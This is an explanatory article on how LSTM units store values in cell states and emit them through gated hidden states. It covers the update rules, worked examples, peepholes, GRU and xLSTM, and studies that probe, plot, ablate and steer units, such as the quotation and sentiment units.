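# What LSTM units store and what they emit: gates, cell states and hidden states

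## How an LSTM unit stores one value and emits another

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. These numbers are the network's only record of the elements it has already read. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is the best-known recurrent design. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced it in *Long Short-Term Memory* to solve a training problem, and by the mid-2010s researchers were using it for speech recognition, machine translation, image captioning and language models. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. In a character-level model, each piece is a single letter, space or punctuation mark.

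Language processing has since moved to transformers, which draw on all positions in a text directly instead of passing a running summary forward. In *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, a dissertation on the moisture of wildfire fuels, Hirschi (2026) gives two reasons for the move. Recurrent networks have to process a sequence in order, which makes them hard to run in parallel, and they gradually lose information about the distant past. Hirschi considers that loss appropriate, and sometimes desirable, for weather and similar physical systems, where recent conditions matter most.

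Each LSTM unit carries two numbers, one that it stores and one that it emits, whereas a unit in a simpler recurrent network carries only one. The stored and emitted numbers can differ greatly, so anyone examining a trained LSTM to find out what it has retained has to choose which of them to read.

### The update rules

An LSTM layer consists of units, often several hundred of them. A unit, in the sense used throughout, is one coordinate of the layer; many papers call it a "cell" or a "neuron". Each unit has a cell state c, which is the value it stores, and a hidden state h, which is the value it emits. At every step t the unit updates both:

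cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old cell state the unit keeps. Despite the gate's name, a value near 1 means the unit keeps nearly all of it. The candidate g is new content between −1 and 1, and the input gate i sets how much of it the unit adds to the cell state. In the lower line, tanh maps the cell state, however large, into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the unit emits.

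None of the gates is a fixed setting. Each takes a fresh value at each step from the current input xₜ and from the hidden states of the whole layer at the previous step, hₜ₋₁. For the forget gate the formula is

f = σ(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training determines the weights W and U and the constant b. The input and output gates have the same form with their own weights, and the candidate has it too, with tanh in place of σ. Hirschi writes the equations this way, and Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, use the same rules with the constants left out for brevity. The cell state c does not appear in the formula for any gate, and a good deal follows from its absence.

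The upper rule adds to the previous cell state, whereas a simple recurrent network recomputes its value from scratch. When f, i and g are all near 1, the cell state can grow by almost 1 at each step, so it can be close to 50 after fifty steps, while the hidden state stays between −1 and 1.

### A worked example

Unit A starts with a cell state of zero. At step 1 it writes 0.8 while its output gate is at 0.02. Since tanh(0.8) is 0.664, the unit emits 0.02 × 0.664, or 0.013. For the next eight steps the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, so the cell state stays at 0.8. At step 10 the output gate rises to 0.95 and the unit emits 0.63. A second unit, B, has the same gate settings but writes −0.8.

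| Step | f | i | o | c of unit A | h of unit A | c of unit B | h of unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (write) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.013 | −0.8 | −0.013 |
| 2 to 9 (hold) | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.013 | −0.8 | −0.013 |
| 10 (release) | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.8 | −0.63 |

For nine steps, the two units have opposite cell states, which differ by 1.6, but their hidden states differ by less than 0.03. At step 10, the difference between the hidden states rises to 1.26, nearly fifty times as large, although neither cell state has changed since step 1.

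The example rounds the gate values to 0 and 1, which a sigmoid approaches but never reaches. With a forget gate of 0.99, the stored 0.8 would have decayed to about 0.74 by the end of the hold, so the forget gate's typical value determines how long a unit's memory lasts.

### What reaches the rest of the network

Other units, the gates, the layers above and the final output all receive h, not c. Hirschi points out that the cell states in a layer still affect one another, because every gate receives the full vector of hidden states and each hidden state carries some information about its cell state. But this effect has to pass through the output gate. During the hold in the example, the rest of the network would behave almost identically with unit A or unit B.

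The output gate can shrink the emitted value almost to zero, but it cannot completely erase the stored value c from the output. The gate's sigmoid is greater than zero for every finite input, and tanh(c) has the same sign as c, so their product, which the unit emits, also has the sign of c. A unit storing −0.8 with its gate at 0.02 emits a small negative number, and it would still emit a negative number with the gate at 0.0002.

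The size of the stored value c cannot be recovered from a single emitted value h. An h of 0.013 could come from a c of 0.8 with the output gate o nearly shut, or from a c of 0.014 with o at 0.95. Dividing h by o and inverting the tanh would recover c, but the receiving units get only h.

How strongly h responds to a change in c follows from differentiating the lower update rule:

∂h/∂c = o × (1 − tanh²(c))

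Either factor can bring the response close to zero, so that a change in the stored value barely affects the emitted one. This happens when the output gate is nearly shut. At c = 0.8, the response is 0.53 with o at 0.95 and 0.011 with o at 0.02. It also happens when c is large, because tanh flattens. With o at 0.95, a cell state of 3 gives a hidden state of 0.945 and a cell state of 6 gives 0.950, so doubling the cell state changes the output by about 0.5%. A running count held in c can therefore become nearly unreadable in h.

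A closed output gate can open at the next step, and the unit then emits the stored content at nearly full strength. The flattening caused by tanh lasts as long as the cell state stays large, whatever the output gate does.

The values of output gates in trained networks seem to vary over time. Karpathy and colleagues measured the fraction of time each gate in their character-level models spent saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. They found no unit whose output gate consistently revealed or consistently blocked its stored value. The hidden state h at one step may therefore reflect a stored value that h a few characters later does not.

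### Why the designers withheld the contents

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from a problem in how recurrent networks learn. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer and sends an error signal backwards through the earlier steps to adjust the weights. Along a single path, each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value makes the signal shrink. With a weight of 2, the factor is at most 0.5 per step, and less than a millionth of the signal is left after twenty steps, so an event that far back has almost no influence on what the network learns. Large factors cause the opposite problem by making the signal grow exponentially.

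Their remedy was a unit that feeds its stored value back to itself without squashing it, using a weight of exactly 1. The error signal is then multiplied by 1 at each step, so it neither fades nor explodes. They named this loop the constant error carrousel, and it is the cell state of the update rules above with the forget gate held at 1.

On its own, the loop creates two conflicts. The same incoming weight has to let relevant inputs into the store at some moments and keep irrelevant ones out at others. The same outgoing weight has to retrieve the stored content when it is needed and keep it from disturbing the receiving unit when it is not. Suppose a unit stores the opening symbol of a string, and that symbol matters only for predicting the last one. A large outgoing weight helps at the final step but adds a misleading contribution at every step before it, while a small weight avoids the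 disturbance but makes the stored symbol useless. Training would push the weight up and down without settling.

The gates resolve this conflict by making the weights depend on context. If w is the outgoing weight and o is the output gate's activation, the content reaches the receiver with an effective strength of w × o, and o can be 0.02 for most of the string and 0.95 at the end. The input gate similarly scales what is written to the unit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected the reading conflict to appear late in training, after the network has learned to reduce the easier errors that depend on recent input. A unit that then starts to help with long-range errors can suddenly spoil predictions that seemed under control. Graves, Eck and colleagues later described the output gate as a way for a block of cells to take itself "offline".

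The same two inventors tested storage over long gaps in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*. The network read a sequence of number pairs, each made up of a random value between −1 and 1 and a marker, and at the end had to output the rescaled sum of the two marked values. With sequences of about 1,000 steps, training took an average of 853,000 sequences over ten trials, and the trained network then got about 1 of 2,560 test sequences wrong. A cell state can evidently hold a real number fairly precisely over many steps. The experiment had no comparison network without an output gate, so it did not isolate that gate's effect.

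*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff et al., 2015) removed one component of the LSTM at a time and searched over training settings for each variant. Removing the output gate made results significantly worse on speech and handwriting recognition. Removing the squashing function at the output, the tanh in hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ), made them significantly worse on all three of the paper's datasets. The paper suggests this is because the unit's output can in principle grow without limit when the tanh is removed. On this evidence, the flattening that hides large cell states from the rest of the network also helps the LSTM work.

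### The forget gate and the peephole

The original unit had no forget gate. Its rule was cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + i × g, so old content stayed until new content of the opposite sign cancelled it. This is tolerable when the data comes in separate sequences and the network is reset between them. In a continual stream with no marked ends, however, the cell state may grow indefinitely and the network may eventually break down. To prevent this, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate in 2000, which lets the unit learn when to reset itself. Greff and colleagues found that removing either the forget gate or the output squashing hurt performance on all three datasets they tested.

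Because gates depend on h and not on c, a shut output gate also keeps a unit's stored value from influencing the unit's own gates. In the worked example, the 0.8 in unit A has almost no effect on when the unit's output gate opens, which depends instead on the current input and what other units emit. Gers and Schmidhuber proposed the peephole connection in 2000 to get around this. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) describes it as an extra term, taken from the cell, in the sum that feeds each gate. In *Enhanced prediction of stock markets using a novel deep learning model PLSTM-TAL*, a stock-forecasting paper that uses the variant, the forget and input gates receive the previous cell state, and the output gate receives the newly updated one.

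Peepholes are useful in timing tasks. For example, a unit might add 1 to its cell state at every step and need to open its output gate after 50 steps but not after 49. The tanh of 49 and the tanh of 50 agree to more than forty decimal places, so h would be useless for telling the two steps apart, even with the gate open. A peephole uses c before the tanh is applied. With a peephole weight of 8 and a constant of −396, the sum feeding the output gate is −4 at step 49 and +4 at step 50, and the gate goes from 0.018 to 0.982. These weights are only an illustration, and a trained network need not arrive at them. In *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002) found that LSTMs with peepholes could learn to distinguish spikes 50 steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart without the help of shorter training examples.

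Hirschi, like Karpathy and colleagues, uses the standard LSTM equations, which have no peephole connections. In this version, the unit's own gates, like the rest of the network, get information about the cell state only through h.

### Designs with a different store

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM from 2014. It keeps one number per unit:

hₜ = (1 − z) × hₜ₋₁ + z × h̃

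Here z is an update gate between 0 and 1, and h̃ is the candidate. The unit keeps its value when z is 0 and replaces it with h̃ when z is 1. A GRU unit has no separate cell state or output gate, so a unit that holds 0.8 also emits 0.8 at every step of the hold. The reset gate can mask the old value when the layer forms new candidates, but the gates, the layers above and the output still receive that value in full.

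A GRU has neither an output gate nor a tanh at its output, so it emits the same value it stores. Greff and colleagues suggest that it can do without the tanh because its state is bounded. Its two mixing weights, 1 − z and z, add up to 1, so the new value always lies between the old value and the candidate, whereas an LSTM's cell state can grow without limit.

A GRU has no output gate and so cannot withhold what it stores, but it did no worse than an LSTM in a comparison by Karpathy and colleagues. They trained both kinds of network on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel and measured prediction loss, where lower is better. The best LSTM reached 1.082 on the novel and 0.840 on the code, while the best GRU reached 1.077 and 0.829. The output gate solves a real problem in training, but on these texts a network without one learned other weights that worked about as well.

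Beck and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, went the other way and enlarged the store. They introduced two kinds of unit, both with input and forget gates built on an exponential function, which can rise above 1. The one they call sLSTM keeps a scalar cell state c together with a second running number n, the accumulated weight of everything written so far. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its output as

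h = o × c / n

Dividing c by n replaces tanh, so the output no longer flattens at large c. But the output still doesn't show how easily the next input could change it. For example, a unit with c = 5 and n = 10 and a unit with c = 0.5 and n = 1 both emit half of o. If each keeps all of its c and n and writes a 1 at full weight, c/n rises to 0.55 in the first unit, which has the longer history, and to 0.75 in the second.

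In the mLSTM the memory is a square matrix C. At each step the unit forms a content vector v and a vector k that works as an address, and adds their product v·kᵀ to the matrix. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a query vector q, normalises the result, and scales it with an output gate as before. Suppose it has stored v₁ under k₁ and v₂ under k₂, at full weight, and the two addresses are at right angles and have length 1. A query equal to k₁ returns only v₁. The matrix still holds v₂, but the unit emits none of it, even with the output gate fully open. A 64 by 64 matrix holds 4,096 numbers and the unit emits 64 per step, so the difference between what is stored and what is emitted is, if anything, greater than in the 1997 design.

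The mLSTM also drops the connections from one step's hidden states to the next, so what a layer emits at one step doesn't affect what it stores or emits at the next. In a standard LSTM, the hidden states feed into every gate at the following step. *xLSTM-SENet* (2025), which uses the mLSTM to remove noise from speech, notes that dropping these connections lets the computation run in parallel.

### Plotting, probing, ablation and intervention

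Researchers have four main ways of finding out what a unit does, and for an LSTM the results of each depend on whether they apply it to the cell state c, the hidden state h or a gate.

Plotting is the oldest and simplest way to inspect a unit. One runs the network over a text and displays the unit's value at each step along the text. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. Tanh(c) leaves out the output gate but still squashes large values of c towards −1 or +1. Unit A from the worked example would appear in the same shade of blue from step 1 to step 10, whereas in a plot of h it would be nearly blank until the last step. Plots are good for coming up with hypotheses, but among several hundred units, some will match a pattern by chance.

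A probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a network's internal values. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the values contain information about the property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and urge care about what one may conclude from the presence of information alone. The LSTM shows why this care is needed. During the hold, a probe on c easily separates unit A from unit B. A probe on h might also separate them, because the sign survives and a probe weight of 75 turns ±0.013 into about ±1. The network's own weights may be far smaller, in which case the probe can detect the property even though it has hardly any effect on the network at that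 step. A probe on h can also fail because the output gate varies. If the gate ranges between 0.02 and 0.95, the same content appears in h at scales that differ almost fiftyfold, and a simple probe may not work across all of them.

Researchers can also test what a unit does by changing its values. In an ablation, the researcher fixes an internal value to zero or to its average and measures what the network loses. The average is often fairer, because a unit that always emits 0.9 acts as a constant offset for the units it feeds, and setting it to zero would disrupt them even though it carries no information about the input. In an intervention, the researcher changes a value during processing and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If unit A stores the sign of something, flipping its cell state from 0.8 to −0.8 at step 5 should change very little until step 10, when the unit should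 emit −0.63. The result is unlikely to match both the predicted delay and the predicted direction by accident.

Zeroing h silences a unit only for as long as the researcher keeps doing it, but zeroing c once permanently erases the stored value. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a system's state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what it does next. An LSTM's state therefore includes both vectors, since the previous h enters the gates and the previous c enters the sum. If a researcher sets unit A's hidden state to zero at step 5, the rest of the network loses a contribution of 0.013. The cell state still holds 0.8, so the unit emits 0.63 at step 10, barring a small indirect effect through the gates. If the researcher instead sets the cell state to zero at step 5, the immediate loss is equally small, but the unit emits 0 at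 step 10 because it has no stored value left when the output gate opens.

The effect of clearing the cell state also depends on when in the step it happens. If a researcher clears the old cell state before every update, the update rule reduces to cₜ = i × g, so the unit loses what it had stored but still emits what it has just written. Clearing the cell state after the update and before the output removes the new content too, so h becomes zero. Both procedures could be called ablating the cell, but they can give quite different estimates of how much a network depends on what the unit had stored.

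## Cells in character-level language models: line position, quotations and sentiment

Researchers got an early look at what LSTM units store after training on ordinary text by plotting the units' values. Karpathy and colleagues pointed out that one can easily set weights by hand so that a unit tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. As far as they knew, nobody had shown that a network learns such weights from real data. There was reason to doubt that it would, because gradient descent might settle on another solution, and a common training shortcut stops a network from learning directly from events that are far apart.

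The LSTMs were trained on two texts. *War and Peace* has about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, while the Linux kernel source has about 6.2 million and is far more structured, with brackets, comments and indentation. The models had one to three layers with 64 to 512 units per layer, and assigned probabilities to 87 possible characters for the novel and 101 for the code.

### Units that follow the structure of a text

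In the best LSTM for each text, Karpathy and colleagues found several units whose stored value tracked a recognisable property of the text. One starts high at the start of a line and falls slowly with each character until the next line break, so its value indicates the position in the line. Another switches on inside quotation marks. In the kernel code, some units switch on inside the parenthesis after an "if" or inside comments and strings, and one grows stronger as the indentation deepens.

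The colours in these plots show tanh(c), not the emitted value. A quotation unit that stays blue through a long speech is storing something throughout, but the plot would look the same whether its output gate was open the whole time or nearly shut until a closing mark became likely.

The colour of the line-position unit changes gradually, so its cell state must spend much of the line in the range where tanh is not flat, roughly between −2 and 2. The other units can therefore read the position whenever the output gate is open. If the cell state simply counted from 0 to 70, tanh would be nearly flat for most of the line, and the other units could not read the position there.

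### A quotation longer than the training window

One quotation unit held its value for about 230 characters, although Karpathy and colleagues had unrolled the network for only 100 steps in training, so the error signal travelled back through at most 100 characters. If the network failed to predict a closing mark 230 characters after the opening one, that error could not adjust how the network responded to the opening mark, so training never directly rewarded a memory of that length.

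They hypothesise that such units first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because a quotation unit only has to write a value at the opening mark, keep it, and clear it at the closing mark, however long the quotation is. Weights that do this over 40 characters should also do it over 400, provided the forget gate is close enough to 1. If the gate stays at 0.99, the unit has 37% of its stored value left after 100 characters and 10% after 230. If it stays at 0.999, the unit has 90% left after 100 characters and 79% after 230.

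Another of their experiments fits the first half of the hypothesis. They compared the LSTM's predictions during training with those of small networks that received only the last few characters. In the first iterations the LSTM behaved most like the network that received one character, and later like those that received two, three and four in turn, so it seems to learn short dependencies first. But the comparison covers only a few characters and is therefore weak evidence about what happens between 100 and 230 characters.

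A steady tanh(c) can also arise without long storage in the unit. Suppose the forget gate is only 0.9, but the unit adds 0.08 to its cell state at each step inside the quotation. The cell state then settles at 0.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.8, and stays there as long as the additions continue. For that to happen, something else in the network has to signal that the quotation is still open. The memory would then lie in a loop through the hidden states of several units, but the plot of this unit would still be an even blue. Distinguishing such a loop from long storage in the unit requires the unit's own gate values as well as its colour.

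### What the gates do

The saturation measurements by Karpathy and colleagues cover the gates of whole layers and do not single out the units in the plots.

Many forget gates were above 0.9 much of the time, and several were almost always above it. Karpathy and colleagues describe the units with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which add up whatever they write and lose almost none of it. The 0.9 threshold is too low to guarantee this. A gate that stays just above 0.9 keeps about 35% of the stored value after ten characters and almost nothing after a hundred, while a gate at 0.999 keeps most of it for two hundred, yet both count as saturated. The statistic therefore identifies units that could have long memories, but it doesn't measure how long those memories last.

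No unit in these networks had a forget gate that was always shut, so every unit carried over at least some of its stored value some of the time. A unit with an always-shut forget gate would work in a purely feed-forward way, since its cell state would be just i × g, computed afresh at every step from the current input and the previous hidden states.

No output gate consistently revealed or blocked its unit's contents, but a gate could still have stayed near 0.5. The hidden state would then be about half of tanh(c), and the coloured plots would be a fair guide to what the unit emits.

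In the upper layers, most gates were almost fully open or fully closed, but gates in the first layer were rarely close to either extreme. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models but could not explain it. Their GRU showed a similar pattern. Its first-layer update gates were rarely near 0, so the layer seldom kept its old values, and its reset gates were almost never fully open, so it made little use of those values in forming new ones. If the first layer of an LSTM rarely has forget gates above 0.9, its units can't hold information for long on their own, so a unit that keeps track of a quotation for 230 characters is probably in a higher layer.

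### Closing braces at a distance

To test whether a network's long memory improves its predictions, Karpathy and colleagues compared the network with n-gram models. An n-gram model uses counts from the training text to predict the next character from only the n characters before it.

The 20-gram model had a loss of 1.195 on the novel and 0.889 on the code, compared with 1.082 and 0.840 for the best LSTMs. The n-gram file took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes. Karpathy and colleagues treated the LSTMs' lower loss as only weak evidence of long memory, because the n-gram model used a smoothing method meant for words, which may not work well for characters.

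Closing braces gave a clearer result. In the kernel's C code, a pair of braces encloses a block, and the two can be tens or hundreds of characters apart. The closing braces in the test text were grouped by their distance from the matching opening brace, and the probability that each model gave to the correct character was averaged for each group. When the distance was 20 characters or less, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the opening brace falls outside the 20-gram model's context, and that model's average stayed roughly level. The LSTM's lead grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

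This is good evidence that the network uses information from more than 20 characters back. That information may not be a record of the opening brace, because the layout of earlier lines can also help predict where a block will end. The comparison measures only predictions, so it cannot identify which units are responsible. The LSTM's lead could come from one unit that stores the information clearly or from two hundred units that each store a little of it. Showing that a particular unit is responsible would require ablating it and checking whether the lead at 40 or 60 characters disappears.

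The same caution applies to the line-position unit. *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted line breaks much better than the 20-gram model did. Karpathy and colleagues remarked that the unit seems well suited to predicting them. This is reasonable, but they inferred it from the match between the plot and the task.

Their error analysis suggests that the network kept no usable record of recently seen words. They counted a character as an error if the model had given it a probability below 0.5, and the best LSTM got 42% of the *War and Peace* test characters wrong. If it failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it nearly always failed again the second time, with almost the same pattern of errors, even when the two were a few words apart. A record of the first occurrence would have helped it predict the second. Errors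 of this kind made up about 6% of the total.

A larger network did not fix this. Its extra capacity mostly improved short-range prediction. The smallest LSTM made about 44,000 more errors than the best one, which had 26 times as many parameters. An n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided about 36,000 of those extra errors.

### Searching a text for the same pattern

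Readers who see a pattern in a plot of one passage may not check whether it holds elsewhere. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is an interactive tool that makes this check easier. It draws each unit's value as a line along the text. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool picks out the units that stay above the threshold for the whole stretch. The user can also require those units to be below it just before or just after. The tool then searches the data for other stretches where mostly the same units are above the threshold and lists the 50 best matches, with labels such as parts of speech if the user has supplied them.

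The tool can display cell states, hidden states or gates. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with, but for simplicity they call all three "hidden states", so a reader who takes the term literally may misread their plots.

Strobelt and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an artificial language of brackets and digits. Brackets nest up to four deep, and each digit must equal its depth, as in 0(1(22)1)0. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol and plotted its cell states, which changed mostly at brackets. When they selected an opening bracket and the 4 that followed it, several units were on over that stretch. The search returned other stretches at depth four, and their varying lengths count against the units merely marking the first symbol or two after a bracket.

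The procedure improves on a single plot because a reading based on the first passage can be tested on the other passages and checked against the true depth. It still tests only correlation. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis and is meant to provide clues for further analysis. The bracket language is also a favourable case, since the network needs the depth to predict any digit. The plots show the cell state c, so they do not show how much of the depth signal each unit emits at a given step.

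The threshold also excludes units that mark a property with a strongly negative value, because the tool counts a unit as on only when its value is above the threshold. Such a search would miss unit B in the earlier worked example, which stored −0.8, although it holds exactly as much information as unit A.

On real text, the tool worked better for groups of units than for single ones. Strobelt and colleagues trained a word-level LSTM on newspaper text and selected the phrase "a very marked improvement". The phrases the tool matched to it were all noun phrases, most with different words. The researchers then recorded, outside the tool, which units were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled set. The two kinds of phrase separated clearly, without any single unit having to stand for "noun phrase".

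### A unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable or unfavourable, which is less directly visible in the text than quotation marks or brackets.

The three worked at the AI company OpenAI and trained a much larger network, a single layer of 4,096 units, for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read and predicted text one byte at a time, which for English is nearly always one character. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the next step. This variant is usually abbreviated to mLSTM, but the mLSTM in xLSTM is a different design, a unit with a matrix memory.

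After training the network without sentiment labels, Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from its cell states. For each labelled review, they took the final cell state of every unit and applied tanh, which gave 4,096 numbers as input. The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, against 90.2% for the best earlier system.

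OpenAI's team found the sentiment unit through a classifier rather than by looking through plots. The classifier was trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes a weight to zero unless its feature helps enough. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, then discovered that one of them was highly predictive by itself. Across IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values form two humps, one for unfavourable reviews and one for favourable ones. A single cut-off between the humps classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier with all 4,096 units.

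Radford and colleagues also coloured each character in some reviews by the unit's value. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused large shifts, and the value often moved again at the end of a phrase or sentence. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. They chose these reviews for high contrast, so the examples probably look tidier than usual, and the two humps in the distribution of the unit's values across the full set of reviews are better evidence.

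*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), the version the team submitted to the ICLR conference, reports a second model with the same settings except for how its weights were parameterised. Its best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB, so such units seem to result from something about the data or the design rather than from an accident of training.

### The value that the steering fixed

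Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews with the sentiment unit fixed at 1 or −1 throughout. The reviews were favourable at 1 and unfavourable at −1. Every sample they examined at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, and one printed example opens with "Great little item." They suggest the positive sentences may appear because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

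The accuracy figures come from the cell state, but the steering appears to have changed the hidden state. The caption to the samples in the 2017 paper describes the sentiment "hidden state" as fixed, and the 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* repeats this while labelling the coloured plots as showing the unit's "cell state". The values used, 1 and −1, also suggest the hidden state, since they are the limits of what a unit can emit, whereas a cell state has no such limits.

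This is not conclusive, because Radford and colleagues also use "hidden state" loosely for everything the network carries forward, and the OpenAI post says only that they "overwrite the value" of the unit. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), who reused the method, state more explicitly in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* that they replaced the unit's output values with +1 or −1. But they worked from another group's reimplementation, so their description is indirect evidence about the original. On balance, the hidden state is the more likely reading.

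If so, the probe and the steering concern different quantities. The probe shows that c contains the sentiment of the text so far, and the steering shows that the rest of the network responds to h. These findings are consistent in sign, because h always has the same sign as c, so a favourable stored value can only be emitted as a favourable signal. But fixing h at 1 bypasses the output gate, so the other units receive the signal at full strength at every character, which may never happen when the network runs normally. Fixing c at 1 instead would reveal more about how the network ordinarily uses what the unit stores, because the output gate would still act. The unit would then emit at most 0.76, and much less whenever the gate was nearly shut.

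Radford and colleagues printed five samples in each direction and gave no success rate. Adelani and colleagues measured one by generating 20 continuations for each of 1,000 real reviews in each of two datasets. A separate classifier judged whether each continuation kept the sentiment of the original. On Amazon reviews, the rate was 63.2% for a multiplicative LSTM without steering and 70.7% with it. On Yelp reviews of businesses such as restaurants, the rate was 71.0% without steering and 70.1% with it.

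The effect was therefore modest in one dataset and absent in the other, and about three continuations in ten still had the wrong sentiment. Some of these apparent failures must be mistakes by the classifier that judged them, which was about 96% accurate on real reviews and may do worse on generated text. The original review also influences the continuation in both conditions, so the figures may understate the effect of steering when the network starts without any text. Even so, they don't support the idea that a single control sets the sentiment of the output.

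### Deleting the unit

The small difference between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains, but that doesn't follow, because the other units would also add little if they held the same information.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by leaving the unit out. They used Radford and colleagues' released weights and trained new classifiers on four sets of reviews. The classifiers had the following accuracy in per cent.

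| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by less than 0.7 points on three of the sets and rose slightly on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford set, each with 100 units chosen at random, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. A few other single units did nearly as well as the sentiment unit. Sentiment is evidently spread over a large part of the network, though it is unusually concentrated in this unit. The unit alone comes closest to the full network's accuracy on IMDB, the set that Radford and colleagues used for their headline comparison.

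Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's input but left it in place in the LSTM. The unit still sent its hidden state to the other units at every step, and they may have picked up some of their sentiment information from it. The result shows that a classifier can detect sentiment without this unit's value. The experiment didn't test how well the network would track sentiment, or predict the next character, if the unit emitted nothing while the LSTM read the text.

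They also trained their own copy of the model and again found a strongly predictive unit, as NVIDIA had in an earlier reproduction. In both copies, the unit had the opposite sign to the original, so negative values indicated favourable sentiment. Nothing in the LSTM architecture favours one sign over the other, so anyone who steers a retrained network first needs to check what each sign means.

Another of their experiments bears on how long the contents last. They added one word, "Wonderful" or "Terrible", to the end of each test review and classified the final state as before. On the Stanford set, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". The 52.17% is close to what calling every review favourable would give. On the much longer IMDB reviews, a single word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30% and 53.17% respectively. When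 they averaged each unit's value over the whole review instead of taking the last one, accuracy barely changed on the short reviews and fell by about three points at most on IMDB.

These classifiers used all the units, so the result doesn't isolate the sentiment unit, but it agrees with Radford and colleagues' description of that unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. They also suspected that their model's representation of a long document mostly reflects the last few sentences. The final cell states can keep a sentiment estimate for as long as the text supports it, but a few strong words at the end can replace it. A quotation flag, by contrast, should stay unchanged until the closing mark.

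### Existence, prevalence and use

Picking out units by eye can show that interpretable units exist, but not how common they are. Karpathy and colleagues reported "multiple" interpretable units without giving a number or a share. Their best *War and Peace* LSTM had 1,536 units, enough for some to match a feature of the text by chance.

Strobelt and colleagues come closest to estimating how common such units are. They tried many models and found that, in text, single units with a clear meaning were rare apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were less rare in data with more regular long-term structure. For example, in an LSTM trained on chord sequences from rock and pop songs, some single units switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. The units in the coloured plots therefore seem to be real but not typical of what an LSTM learns from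 text.

The evidence for the sentiment unit is stronger. A classifier identified it, a cut-off on its value separated positive from negative reviews that had not been used to choose it, and retrained networks developed a similar unit. Changing what the unit emits, known as steering, can also change what the network writes, which is some evidence that the network uses the unit. This is stronger evidence than any plot, but the steering signal was artificially strong and the measured effect was small. The result is compatible with the finding that many other units also carry sentiment.

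Later work on transformers has moved from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of many internal values. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of language models, one such direction captures most of the sentiment in a text, so no single value has to represent it. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour, both in toy tasks and on the Stanford set. Radford and colleagues had wondered whether the LSTM's design encourages single-unit features, because its gates act on each unit separately.

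None of this evidence shows that the network uses the quotation unit. The corresponding test would clear the unit's cell state halfway through a long quotation and check whether the network still predicts a closing quotation mark. Karpathy and colleagues reported no such test, though other researchers later ablated the units that carry grammatical number.

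## Cells that count: bracket languages and translation length

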